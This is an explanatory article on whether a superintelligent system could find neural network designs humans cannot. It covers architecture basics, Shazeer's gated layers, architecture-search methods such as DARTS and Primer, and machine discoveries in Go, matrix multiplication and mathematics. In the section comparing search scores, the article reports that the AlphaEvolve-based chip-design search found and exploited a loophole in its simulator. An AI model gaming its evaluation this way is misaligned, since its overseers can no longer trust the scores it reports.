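# Could a superintelligent system find neural network designs that humans cannot, and why are candidate designs hard to test?

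## What the question means and how a neural network is designed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. The network's architecture, which somebody has to choose before training starts, specifies which operations the network contains, their order, and how they connect. People designed most of the architectures in use. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) called manual design slow and error-prone in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of attempts to automate the work, and researchers have since handed parts of it to search programs and language models. Could a system far more capable than any person find architectures that people never would? The second question, why candidate designs are hard to test, matters because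 a proposed architecture is of little use until somebody knows how good it is. The ordinary way to find out is to train it.

### From the plan to the trained network

A very small example helps distinguish the terms. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a complete language model written in 200 lines of Python. It learns from a list of about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones. A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words in commercial systems. The tokens in *microgpt* are the 26 letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start and end of a name.

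The architecture takes up a few settings and a few dozen lines of code. Each token becomes a list of 16 numbers. A single layer then processes the list in an attention part, which is split into four "heads" that work side by side, and a feed-forward part, which widens the list to 64 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and narrows it back to 16. These decisions fix the number of weights at 4,192: 432 to turn tokens into lists, 256 to mark their positions, 1,024 for attention, 2,048 for the feed-forward part and 432 to produce the final scores. They do not fix the weights' values, which the program sets to small random numbers and training then adjusts. Adding a second layer changes the architecture and raises the count to 7,264, whereas training on names of cities instead of first names produces different weights within the same architecture.

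Language models are trained using a measure of error called the loss. At each position the network outputs 27 probabilities, one per token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A network that gives every token equal probability has a loss of −log(1/27), about 3.3. Each training step takes one name, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. After 1,000 steps, which took roughly a minute on Karpathy's laptop, the loss was about 2.37. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss. Here it fell from 27 to a little under 11, so the trained network's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens.

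The loss before training shows almost nothing about how good a design is. Small random weights make the 27 probabilities nearly equal, so good and poor architectures both start near 3.3. Karpathy's first step printed 3.366. Some limits do follow from the design alone. The textbook chapter *The XOR Problem* proves that a single-layer network cannot compute "one or the other but not both", whatever its weights, and that one extra layer removes the obstacle. But even when suitable weights exist, there may be no known way to reach them by training. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same course, says that in 1969 a person could set the weights of such a two-layer network by hand, but nobody had a broadly effective method of training one. An architecture's worth depends on the weights that training actually reaches, which are hard to predict from the design.

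Two families of architecture are common in this field. A Transformer, the design behind most large language models and Karpathy's toy, alternates between attention, which lets each token draw on all earlier ones, and feed-forward steps, which process each token separately. It keeps a separate record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that length. A linear attention model keeps a memory of fixed size and folds each new token into it. The computation per token stays the same however long the text becomes, but the model cannot look up an individual past token, as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*.

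The trade is easy to see in the formula that Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) give in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. The memory is a matrix S, and token number *t* changes it by the rule

S<sub>t</sub> = F<sub>t</sub> S<sub>t−1</sub> + k<sub>t</sub><sup>⊤</sup> v<sub>t</sub>

where v<sub>t</sub> is the content to store, k<sub>t</sub> is the label to store it under, and F<sub>t</sub> controls how much of the old memory survives. S never grows. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it at about 128 × 128 numbers per head in one current design. An ordinary attention head whose labels and contents are 128 numbers long would hold that many after only 64 tokens, and would go on growing. When Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) proposed an early version in *Transformers are RNNs*, they reported speeds up to 4,000 times higher on very long sequences, at similar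 quality. The fixed memory does lose detail, though, and several recent models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 among them, mix layers of both kinds. Tan and colleagues went through 59 documented model releases up to September 2026 and found no convergence on one attention design. So human designers have yet to settle even the most studied part of the network.

Why don't they simply work out which plan is best? An experiment by a Google researcher gives a fair idea of the difficulty. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared eight versions of the feed-forward part. The standard version computes

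max(xW<sub>1</sub>, 0) W<sub>2</sub>

where x is the incoming list of numbers and the W's are tables of weights. The "gated" versions make two lists from the same input, pass one of them through a simple function f (or, in one version, leave it as it is), and multiply the two entry by entry:

(f(xW) ⊗ xV) W<sub>2</sub>

That takes three tables instead of the standard version's two, so Shazeer cut the width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic equal across all eight candidates. Before training, the candidates look about equally sensible. After 524,288 training steps, the standard version had a loss of 1.677 and the best gated version had a loss of 1.633.

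A shorter run would have revealed that difference but been misleading about another. One ungated version replaces the hard cut at zero with a smooth curve called GELU. After an eighth of the training, it led the standard version by 0.014, nearly three times the spread between repeated runs. By the end, the standard version was ahead by 0.002, effectively a tie given only one full-length run of each. Each full-length run took about 22 hours on a 32-core cluster, based on the time per step that Shazeer reports.

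These were small models. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic in a training run, grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Karpathy's toy model, that product is around 30 million. He says modern large models have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens, so the product is at least 10<sup>23</sup>, over a thousand trillion times as large. A run of that size keeps thousands of processors busy for months. One wrong detail can waste millions of dollars, so teams try ideas on smaller models first and hope the results carry over.

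### Search space, search method, score

Elsken and colleagues divide automated design into three parts, and the division fits human design just as well. The search space is the set of architectures the process can propose. The search method chooses which candidate to try next. The score is an estimate of the candidate's real quality. The simplest way to get a score is to train the candidate normally and measure its loss, but this also takes the most compute.

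Suppose someone wants to improve on Karpathy's network and allows three widths, one to four layers, and any of Shazeer's eight feed-forward versions. The search space then has 3 × 4 × 8 = 96 members. The search method might be to try them all, to pick at random, or to ask an experienced colleague. If each candidate took Shazeer's 22 hours, trying them all would occupy his cluster for almost three months, and real search spaces are larger by many orders of magnitude. Researchers are therefore interested in faster estimates, which *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) defines as any method that quickly predicts performance without full training. One example is to train briefly and extrapolate the learning curve, which can go wrong, as the GELU result shows.

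Failures in the search space, the search method and the score look different. In the example above, no search method can propose linear attention, because linear attention is not among the 96. Elsken and colleagues warn more generally that building knowledge of what works into the search space makes the search easier but may also rule out building blocks beyond that knowledge. A research group has the same problem. Its search space is whatever its members can think of, its search method is their judgement, and its score comes from the experiments they can pay for. To do better, a more capable designer would have to improve at least one of these.

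### Four meanings of "cannot discover"

The claim that a machine could find designs that humans cannot is really several claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

Saying that humans "cannot" find a design sometimes means only that they have not found it yet, which is true of every good design until somebody publishes it. Nobody had reported Shazeer's new gated layers before 2020. A program that found them in 2019 would have saved some time, but it would not have shown that people were unable to find them.

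A much bigger claim is that people would not find the design within any realistic number of years and trials. Whether this is true depends on how many candidates there are, how many of them people can train in a year, and how well human judgement picks the ones worth training. It is also hard to check, because nobody can observe what human researchers would have done over the next fifty years without the machine. The evidence has to be indirect, such as how long experts had worked on a problem before a program beat them, or how many trials each side needed.

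Others mean a design that people could use but not explain. Such designs already exist, some of them made by people. Shazeer's gated layers are now standard in open language models, but he offered no reason why they work and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Six years later, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, still described the reasons as unclear but gave a partial explanation. They studied the condition number, because the larger it is, the more slowly the loss falls and the more steps training needs. They showed that, for *n* training examples of *d* numbers each, gating reduces the condition number from the order of *n/d* to the order of *n/d*². In their experiments, gating sped up training and left the gap between training error and test error about the same. The proof covers two-layer networks with random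 inputs in a simplified mathematical setting, so it does not fully explain why gating works in large models. A person can find a design that nobody can explain by trying eight options and keeping the best, so such a design need not come from a superhuman designer.

The strongest version of the claim, that people could not find the design even in principle, is false for any design with a finite description.

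1. An architecture that a computer can train has a finite description, namely the text of a program that builds and trains it. Karpathy's runs to 200 lines.
2. There are only finitely many texts of any given length, so one can list all texts, the shortest first and alphabetically within each length.
3. Every program therefore stands at some finite place in the list, however ingenious it is.
4. A computer can work down the list, run each text for a fixed number of operations, throw out the ones that crash or run over, and measure the loss of the networks that remain.
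5. So a person with such a computer would in the end hold the design, together with a measurement showing how it compares with everything earlier in the list.

Without the fixed number of operations in step 4, one program that never stops would block all the others. That number has to be large enough for full training, so the person needs hardware that can run the design, but a superintelligence would need that too.

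A person who gets a design from the list also knows how well it performs, and lacks only an understanding of why. This may not count as discovery, since the person did not devise the design. But that objection, like the earlier one about unexplained designs, concerns what people understand rather than which designs they can reach.

The argument shows that no architecture is inherently beyond human reach, but it is useless as a method. A keyboard has about 95 printable characters, so there are about 10<sup>198</sup> possible texts of just 100 characters, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. The remaining dispute is about understanding, and about how many trials and how much computing a designer needs to reach a good architecture.

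### Two simple answers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". AI research is presumably one of those domains, so it seems that such a system would find better neural network designs than humans do.

However, the definition of superintelligence covers only thinking. A system could meet it and still lack processors and time, and much better architectures may not exist. If present designs are already close to the best that the hardware allows, even a perfect designer will gain little from redesigning them.

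The opposite answer is that nobody can skip the experiments. Shazeer's results support this, since it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted from the formula that GELU's early lead would disappear. But fewer experiments might be enough. Experienced researchers already dismiss most candidates without training them, and a better judge might dismiss many more, though how many more is contested. Both answers could also be right, if a superintelligence would find better designs but would still have to train candidates to do so. The disagreement would then be about how many full-scale training runs a human team needs to achieve a given improvement, and how many a far more capable designer would need. Full scale means the size at which an architecture would really be used.

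## What machine search has found in other fields that people had missed

Nobody yet knows how many trials a superintelligence would need, but programs have found things that experts had missed in several narrower fields. Those cases show what such a search depends on. Like neural network design, each has a search space, a search method and a score.

### Moves, algorithms and a learning rule

The best-known case is a move in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than professionals thought sensible in such a position. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves put the probability of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. The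 program chose it anyway because its final choice depended on the estimated chance of winning. AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one.

Any player could have put a stone there, but people didn't recognise that the move was good. People do sometimes recognise such moves. In the fourth game Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo's network also rated at about 1 in 10,000, and he won the game.

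Matrix multiplication gives better support to the claim that people would not have found something within a realistic time. Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers in the textbook way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 table is a 2 × 2 table of smaller 2 × 2 blocks, so using his trick at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and the system keeps those that score well, found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Larger tables split into blocks in the same way, so the saving compounds. The work for *n* × *n* tables grows as

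*n*<sup>log<sub>4</sub> 49</sup> ≈ *n*<sup>2.807</sup>

with Strassen's method and as

*n*<sup>log<sub>4</sub> 48</sup> ≈ *n*<sup>2.792</sup>

with the new one.

Candidates here can be scored exactly. A candidate is a list of products, each a weighted sum of entries from the first table times a weighted sum of entries from the second, plus instructions for adding the products up. Expanding these gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients. The candidate is correct only if all of them match the definition of matrix multiplication, which a laptop can check in a moment.

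Strassen's 49 had stood for 56 years, though nobody knows how much effort people put into this exact case in that time. Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970, but it works only if the order of multiplying two entries makes no difference. That is true of numbers but not of blocks, so the method cannot be nested to handle larger tables. People also caught up quickly. By June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic had a 48-multiplication version that doesn't need complex numbers.

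Chip design offers a rare direct comparison between machine search and human effort. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies, the rules for what a processor discards when its small, fast memory is full. Researchers have held championships for such policies since 2010, and a new winner typically improves processor speed by 1 to 3 percent. On the standard set of test programs, which people had already explored heavily, the system beat the best published policy by 0.9 percent after 18 days. On recorded workloads from Google it won by 5.3 percent after two days, probably in part because people had worked on those much less.

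Gupta and colleagues estimate that the system was three to five times as fast as human designers. If so, people would have reached a similar gain on the standard set in two or three months. People had not found these policies yet, but nothing suggests that they never would have. The system also started from the source code of the best human policy.

The case closest to designing a neural network is finding a learning rule. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from trial and reward, and a learning rule turns its experience into changes to its weights. Researchers developed these rules by hand over many years, basing most of them on the idea that an agent should learn to predict how much reward it will receive. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to concepts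 as basic as that.

Five years later, a DeepMind team with the same lead author reported a rule that outperformed the hand-made ones. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) made the rule itself a neural network. The rule trained many agents on Atari video games, and a program adjusted it in whatever direction raised the agents' rewards. The researchers did not tell the agents what to predict. In the reading notes *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, davidlxu (2026) gives a score of 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of games not used in the search.

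No person would have written down the numbers inside that rule, but the same is true of any trained network. People still designed the agents' architecture, so the search found a way to train networks rather than a network design.

### Whether people could understand the results

Professionals could soon explain that move 37 gave up territory at the edge in return for influence over the centre, and similar moves became more common in human play. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of what it had learned and teach it to people.

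Researchers searched the internal numbers of the chess program AlphaZero for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

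Four players are too few to show how large the effect is. The grandmasters also saw only ideas that had already proved teachable, because the researchers discarded whatever the weaker program failed to learn. Some of AlphaZero's knowledge was new to people and they were able to learn it, but whether they could learn the rest remains untested.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a program to evolve a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 without a clock to measure time. The program could change the settings of 1,800 switches in one corner of the chip. It loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played it tones for about five seconds and measured the output, then bred the next generation from the candidates that scored best. After two to three weeks it had produced a circuit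 that worked but was hard to explain.

Only 32 of the corner's 100 cells mattered, far fewer than an engineer would have expected to need. Five of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when Thompson fixed their values. It apparently relied on physical side effects in that particular silicon, and it worked less well in another part of the chip or at a different temperature. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out much of how the circuit operated, but not every physical effect involved. Engineers had missed such circuits partly because they want a design to work on every chip and so avoid using side effects.

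Researchers have also only partly explained the machine-found learning rule. Oh and colleagues found that the agents had learned to predict, among other things, upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would soon be between its possible actions. These predictions are some of the information the rule uses, but they don't fully explain why it beats the older rules. Shazeer's gated layers, which a person found, similarly lacked a full explanation for years.

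By far the largest set of machine finds comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written, on 372 groups of open problems. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (The Free Press Journal, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 groups and special cases of another 27 percent. One manuscript concerns the exponent in the formulas above, which mathematicians had already lowered in theory to about 2.37. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) describes a claimed reduction to 2.25, which has no practical use so far.

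About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower count of 127 solved problems with Lean proofs, about a third.

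Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. OpenAI has also reworked 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof still needs checking, because the statement in the code may differ from the problem mathematicians had in mind. On October 10 Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the two matched. A similar issue had already arisen with OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that its Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics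 does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.

Expert readers could not understand some of the manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But bad writing can make an ordinary idea unreadable. The result that drew the most attention was a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. People edited its write-up for readability. Human experts had worked through the proof by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

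A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed a month later and is the strongest challenge to the view that people can always follow such results. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran it through several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof. Alpöge says the proof is too long for any human to check. Just reading it at one line per second would take about 590 eight-hour working days.

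People have a correct proof that nobody yet fully understands, but this doesn't show that nobody could understand it. Alpöge steered Claude towards the approach and can describe its main ideas. He expects others to simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately", according to his letter reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. At the end of November, mathematicians had had the proof for less than two weeks, which is too short to conclude that they had tried and failed to understand it.

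None of these cases shows a find that people couldn't understand once they had seen it, but Thompson's circuit and the Riemann proof show that people can have a working result well before they have an explanation. In every case people had missed something, and the matrix result gives some indirect support to the claim that they might have gone on missing it for a long time. The mathematics manuscripts are difficult to use as further evidence because solving an old problem doesn't always take new ideas. The source of the ideas in the Navier–Stokes solution is already in dispute. Information Age reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem themselves, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas. OpenAI denies it.

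### How the scores compare with the scoring of an architecture

Machine discovery has gone furthest where scoring is exact and takes little computation. The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, and a program can play millions of games against itself. DeepMind used 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, to train a network to predict the winner from the position on the board. The network's estimates helped AlphaGo judge a move without playing every continuation to the end.

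An architecture designer would like a similar network that predicts a model's final loss from its design. But training it would require examples of designs paired with their full-scale results, which are scarce. The 59 model releases in Tan and colleagues' survey would be a small training set, and such models differ in their training data as well as their architecture.

Mathematical results are also easier to test than network designs, because a proof or a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices stays correct once it has been shown to be correct. A network's loss varies from one training run to the next, and a good loss in a small model doesn't guarantee a good loss in a large one.

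The hardware cases are more like architecture design. Simulating a billion instructions, as the cache championship requires, can take more than 12 hours for a single test program. Gupta and colleagues therefore scored candidates on shorter runs, such as 100 million instructions, and repeated the long test only for promising ones. Some of the gains on short runs did not carry over to long ones, much as GELU's early lead in Shazeer's experiment disappeared by the end of training. The system also found and exploited a loophole in the simulator, whose developers had assumed that users would act in good faith. Thompson's score accurately measured how a circuit behaved on one chip but was a poor guide to how it would behave on others.

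The machine-found learning rule comes closest to architecture search, since scoring it requires training networks and measuring how well they do. That search had two advantages over a search for language-model architectures. The agents were small and learned from video games, which take little compute to run in large numbers. The rule was also itself a network, so the search could use the agents' rewards to work out which way to adjust each of the rule's numbers. Replacing one kind of layer with another is a choice between separate options, so in its plain form it gives no such direction.

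When scoring a design takes a lot of computing, a more capable designer might compensate by thinking harder, and something like this seems to have happened in mathematics. OpenAI says that an average result took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland regards the single-agent claims as unverified until outsiders can repeat them. Even if the claims are true, mathematics differs from network design. A mathematician or a model can settle a problem by reasoning alone, because the reasoning is the proof, but nobody has a comparable way to derive a trained network's loss from its architecture.

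According to thezvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as possible but adds that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

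People can test architectures by training them at full scale, but each test takes far longer than one of Thompson's. His program ran up to about 250,000 trials of five seconds each. If each trial took 22 hours, as one of Shazeer's full-length runs of a small model did, the same search would occupy Shazeer's cluster for about 630 years.

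## Classical architecture search and its comparison with random choice

Unlike Thompson, researchers who automate architecture design have to train a network in most trials, so they have kept the networks and datasets small and used hundreds of processors at once. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search*, the field became mainstream after one such experiment at Google. Later methods cut the computing by several orders of magnitude, but they also raised the question of whether these searches did much better than picking architectures at random.

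### Three search methods

Zoph and Le (2016) based *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* on the observation that a string of symbols can describe a network. One of their two test problems was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks for images usually consist of convolutions, which slide a small filter across the picture and compute the same weighted sum at every position. For each layer, the string specifies the filter's height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers that feed into it.

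A separate network, the controller, writes the string one choice at a time. It gives each option a probability, draws one, and bases the next probabilities on what it has already drawn. The search repeats four steps:

1. The controller draws a batch of architectures.
2. A program builds each one and trains it on 45,000 images for 50 passes.
3. The program measures each network's accuracy on 5,000 images that it kept out of the training.
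4. A learning rule adjusts the controller's weights so that the choices in the more accurate networks become more probable.

The last step is reinforcement learning, with the architecture as the action and a number that rises with its accuracy as the reward. The rule moves the controller's weights θ in the direction

(1/m) Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log P(a<sub>t</sub> | a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub>) · (R<sub>k</sub> − b)

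where m is the number of architectures in the batch, a<sub>t</sub> is the t-th choice in architecture k, R<sub>k</sub> is that architecture's reward and b is a running average of earlier rewards. The gradient of log P points towards weights that make the choice more likely. An architecture with an above-average reward therefore makes all its choices more likely, and one with a below-average reward makes them all less likely. A poor choice inside a good network gets credit too, and only a large number of trials averages this out.

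The image search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs (the processors on which most networks train). Its best design had an error of 3.65 percent. A comparable human design had 3.74 percent, and another human design that used an additional technique had 3.46 percent. People contributed to the machine's design by choosing where to put two layers that shrink the image. After the search, they also added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error from 4.47 to 3.65 percent.

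Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) later estimated, in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, that this search had taken 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. They made the problem smaller by searching for a building block, called a cell, instead of a whole network. A person decides how many copies of the cell to stack and where to shrink the image, and the search designs a normal cell, which preserves the image size, and a reduction cell, which halves its height and width. Their search ran on 500 GPUs for four days.

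Evolutionary search does not use a controller. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) kept a population of 100 trained networks built from such cells. In each cycle, their program picked 25 networks at random and copied the design of the most accurate one, making one random change, such as rerouting a connection or replacing an operation. It then trained the new network, added it to the population and removed the oldest one.

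In small tests by Real and colleagues, removing the oldest network worked better than removing the worst. They conjectured that this was because training is noisy, so a mediocre design sometimes gets a high score by luck. If the program removed only the worst, a lucky network could stay for the whole experiment and fill the population with its descendants. When every network is soon removed, a design lasts only if its copies keep scoring well each time they are retrained. The conjecture held up in an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise.

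"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random choice, using the same code and five runs of each. Every run trained 20,000 small networks and used 450 GPUs for about a week. Evolution found accurate networks sooner, but reinforcement learning reached about the same accuracy by the end. Random choice ended with less accurate networks than either.

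Both methods get just one number from each network they train, and it does not indicate which change would improve the design. The search for the machine-found learning rule did have such guidance, and Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, obtained it for architectures by temporarily replacing each choice with a mixture. Wherever the cell needs one operation, the search network runs all the candidate operations o and adds up their outputs:

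ō(x) = Σ<sub>o</sub> p<sub>o</sub> · o(x), with p<sub>o</sub> = exp(α<sub>o</sub>) / Σ<sub>o′</sub> exp(α<sub>o′</sub>)

The second expression, called a softmax, turns any list of numbers α into positive shares that add up to 1. With three operations and all the α's at zero, each operation has a share of one third. Raising the first α to 1 changes the shares to about 58, 21 and 21 percent. Because the shares vary smoothly, a program can calculate how a small change in each α would affect the loss.

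The search now has two sets of numbers to fit, the α's, which describe the architecture, and the ordinary weights w. Liu and colleagues wrote this as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over α: L<sub>val</sub>(w\*(α), α)

where w\*(α) = the w that minimises L<sub>train</sub>(w, α)

L<sub>train</sub> is the loss on one half of the training images and L<sub>val</sub> the loss on the other half. Solving the inner problem exactly would require training the network fully after every small change to α. DARTS instead approximates w\* with the result of a single training step from the current weights. It alternates between changing α to lower L<sub>val</sub> and changing w to lower L<sub>train</sub>. At the end it keeps the two strongest connections into each node and trains the resulting network from scratch.

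Splitting the images was important. When Liu and colleagues fitted α and w to all the images together, alternating between the two, their best network had an error of 4.16 percent, worse than their random baseline at 3.29 percent. With the split, DARTS reached 2.76 percent. The searches took four GPU-days, compared with about 2,000 for the cells of Zoph and colleagues and 3,150 for evolution, whose best network of similar size had an error of 2.55 percent. However, DARTS trains a blend of operations during the search that the final network doesn't use, and an operation that helps as part of the blend may not be the best one alone. Liu and colleagues named this mismatch as something to improve.

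### How large one search space is

The DARTS image cell is simple enough that all its possible designs can be counted. It receives the outputs of the two previous cells and contains four nodes. Each node takes two different inputs, chosen from those outputs and any earlier nodes, and applies one of seven operations to each: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling (which summarises neighbouring values by their maximum or average), or no change.

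| Node | Inputs available | Ways to choose two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |

The connections allow 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 patterns. Each node also has 7 × 7 = 49 ways to assign its operations, so the number of cells is

180 × 49<sup>4</sup> = 1,037,664,180

or about 10<sup>9</sup>. A network needs a normal cell and a reduction cell, which makes about 10<sup>18</sup> pairs. Some of these are the same network with its nodes listed in a different order. Four nodes have only 24 orderings, however, so more than 10<sup>15</sup> different pairs remain even after removing every such duplicate.

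Real and colleagues trained 20,000 small networks in a week on 450 GPUs. At that pace, trying all 10<sup>18</sup> pairs would take about a trillion years. Zoph and Le's other search, for a language-model component, tried a similarly small fraction of the possible designs, 15,000 out of roughly 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

Random choice can still work in spaces this large, because its chance of success depends mainly on the proportion of good designs, not on the size of the space. Suppose one network in 100 is good enough. The probability that 300 random picks include at least one good network is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, about 95 percent, whether the space has a million members or 10<sup>18</sup>. If only one network in a billion is good enough, 300 picks will almost certainly include none. The proportion of good designs depends on how people built the space.

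### What the searches found

Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 and then stacked more copies of their best cells to make a network for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. This network, NASNet, classified 82.7 percent of the test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design, and needed 28 percent less arithmetic. AmoebaNet-A, which Real and colleagues evolved, performed about as well at a similar size and reached 83.9 percent when they enlarged it.

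People had supplied most of the components. Zoph and colleagues chose their 13 operations because these were common in published networks, and the stacking pattern also came from people. The search contributed the wiring inside the cell, and some of that wiring was easy to learn from. Real and colleagues noticed that their evolved cells sent unusually many connections to the output. They trained more networks to test whether this helped and found that accuracy rose with the number of such connections, which agreed with an earlier human design.

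For language, the Evolved Transformer (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolutionary search, starting from a population of copies of the human-designed Transformer. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) then searched at a much lower level, over programs made from basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. The search had no ready-made attention or feed-forward parts, but could build attention or something else from these operations.

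Most programs in such a space are useless. When So and colleagues generated random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78 percent became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. A small search that started from random programs found nothing useful, so the main search also began with copies of the Transformer. It scored about 25,000 candidates by their perplexity after a fixed amount of training. Dropping weak candidates early cut the average time to about 1.1 hours per candidate, or about 27,500 hours in total.

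Two of the changes in the winning program accounted for most of its advantage. One squares the output of the cut at zero in the feed-forward part, which becomes

(max(xW<sub>1</sub>, 0))² W<sub>2</sub>

The other change adds a short convolution inside attention, so that each number in a token's internal lists mixes with the corresponding numbers of the two tokens before it. Short convolutions have since become common in linear attention models. With both changes, and some smaller ones, a model of 500 million parameters reached the quality of an ordinary Transformer with 4.2 times less training compute. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed about three times less.

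The program also contained changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some values by −1.12. One change, which made two parts of attention share weights, generally hurt performance. Selection kept these along with the useful changes because it scored only whole programs. Researchers later told them apart by testing the changes one at a time.

The squaring used in Primer is very close to what people already had. A gated layer of the kind Shazeer tested multiplies max(xW, 0) by xV, and if the tables V and W are the same, the product is exactly the square of max(xW, 0), as So and colleagues, who included Shazeer, point out. Other researchers had already studied such functions, though as far as So and colleagues knew, nobody had shown that they help in a Transformer. The search that produced Primer therefore found something people had missed, but this doesn't show that they would have kept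 missing it.

AutoML-Zero (Real, Liang, So and Le, 2020) left even more to the search. Its programs were built from elementary mathematical operations and had to include the learning procedure as well as the network. Good programs are extremely rare in that space, but evolution starting from empty programs found small neural networks and the standard way of training them. People had known about both for decades, and the tasks were tiny. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AutoML-Zero's computing requirements as prohibitive.

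### Tests against random choice

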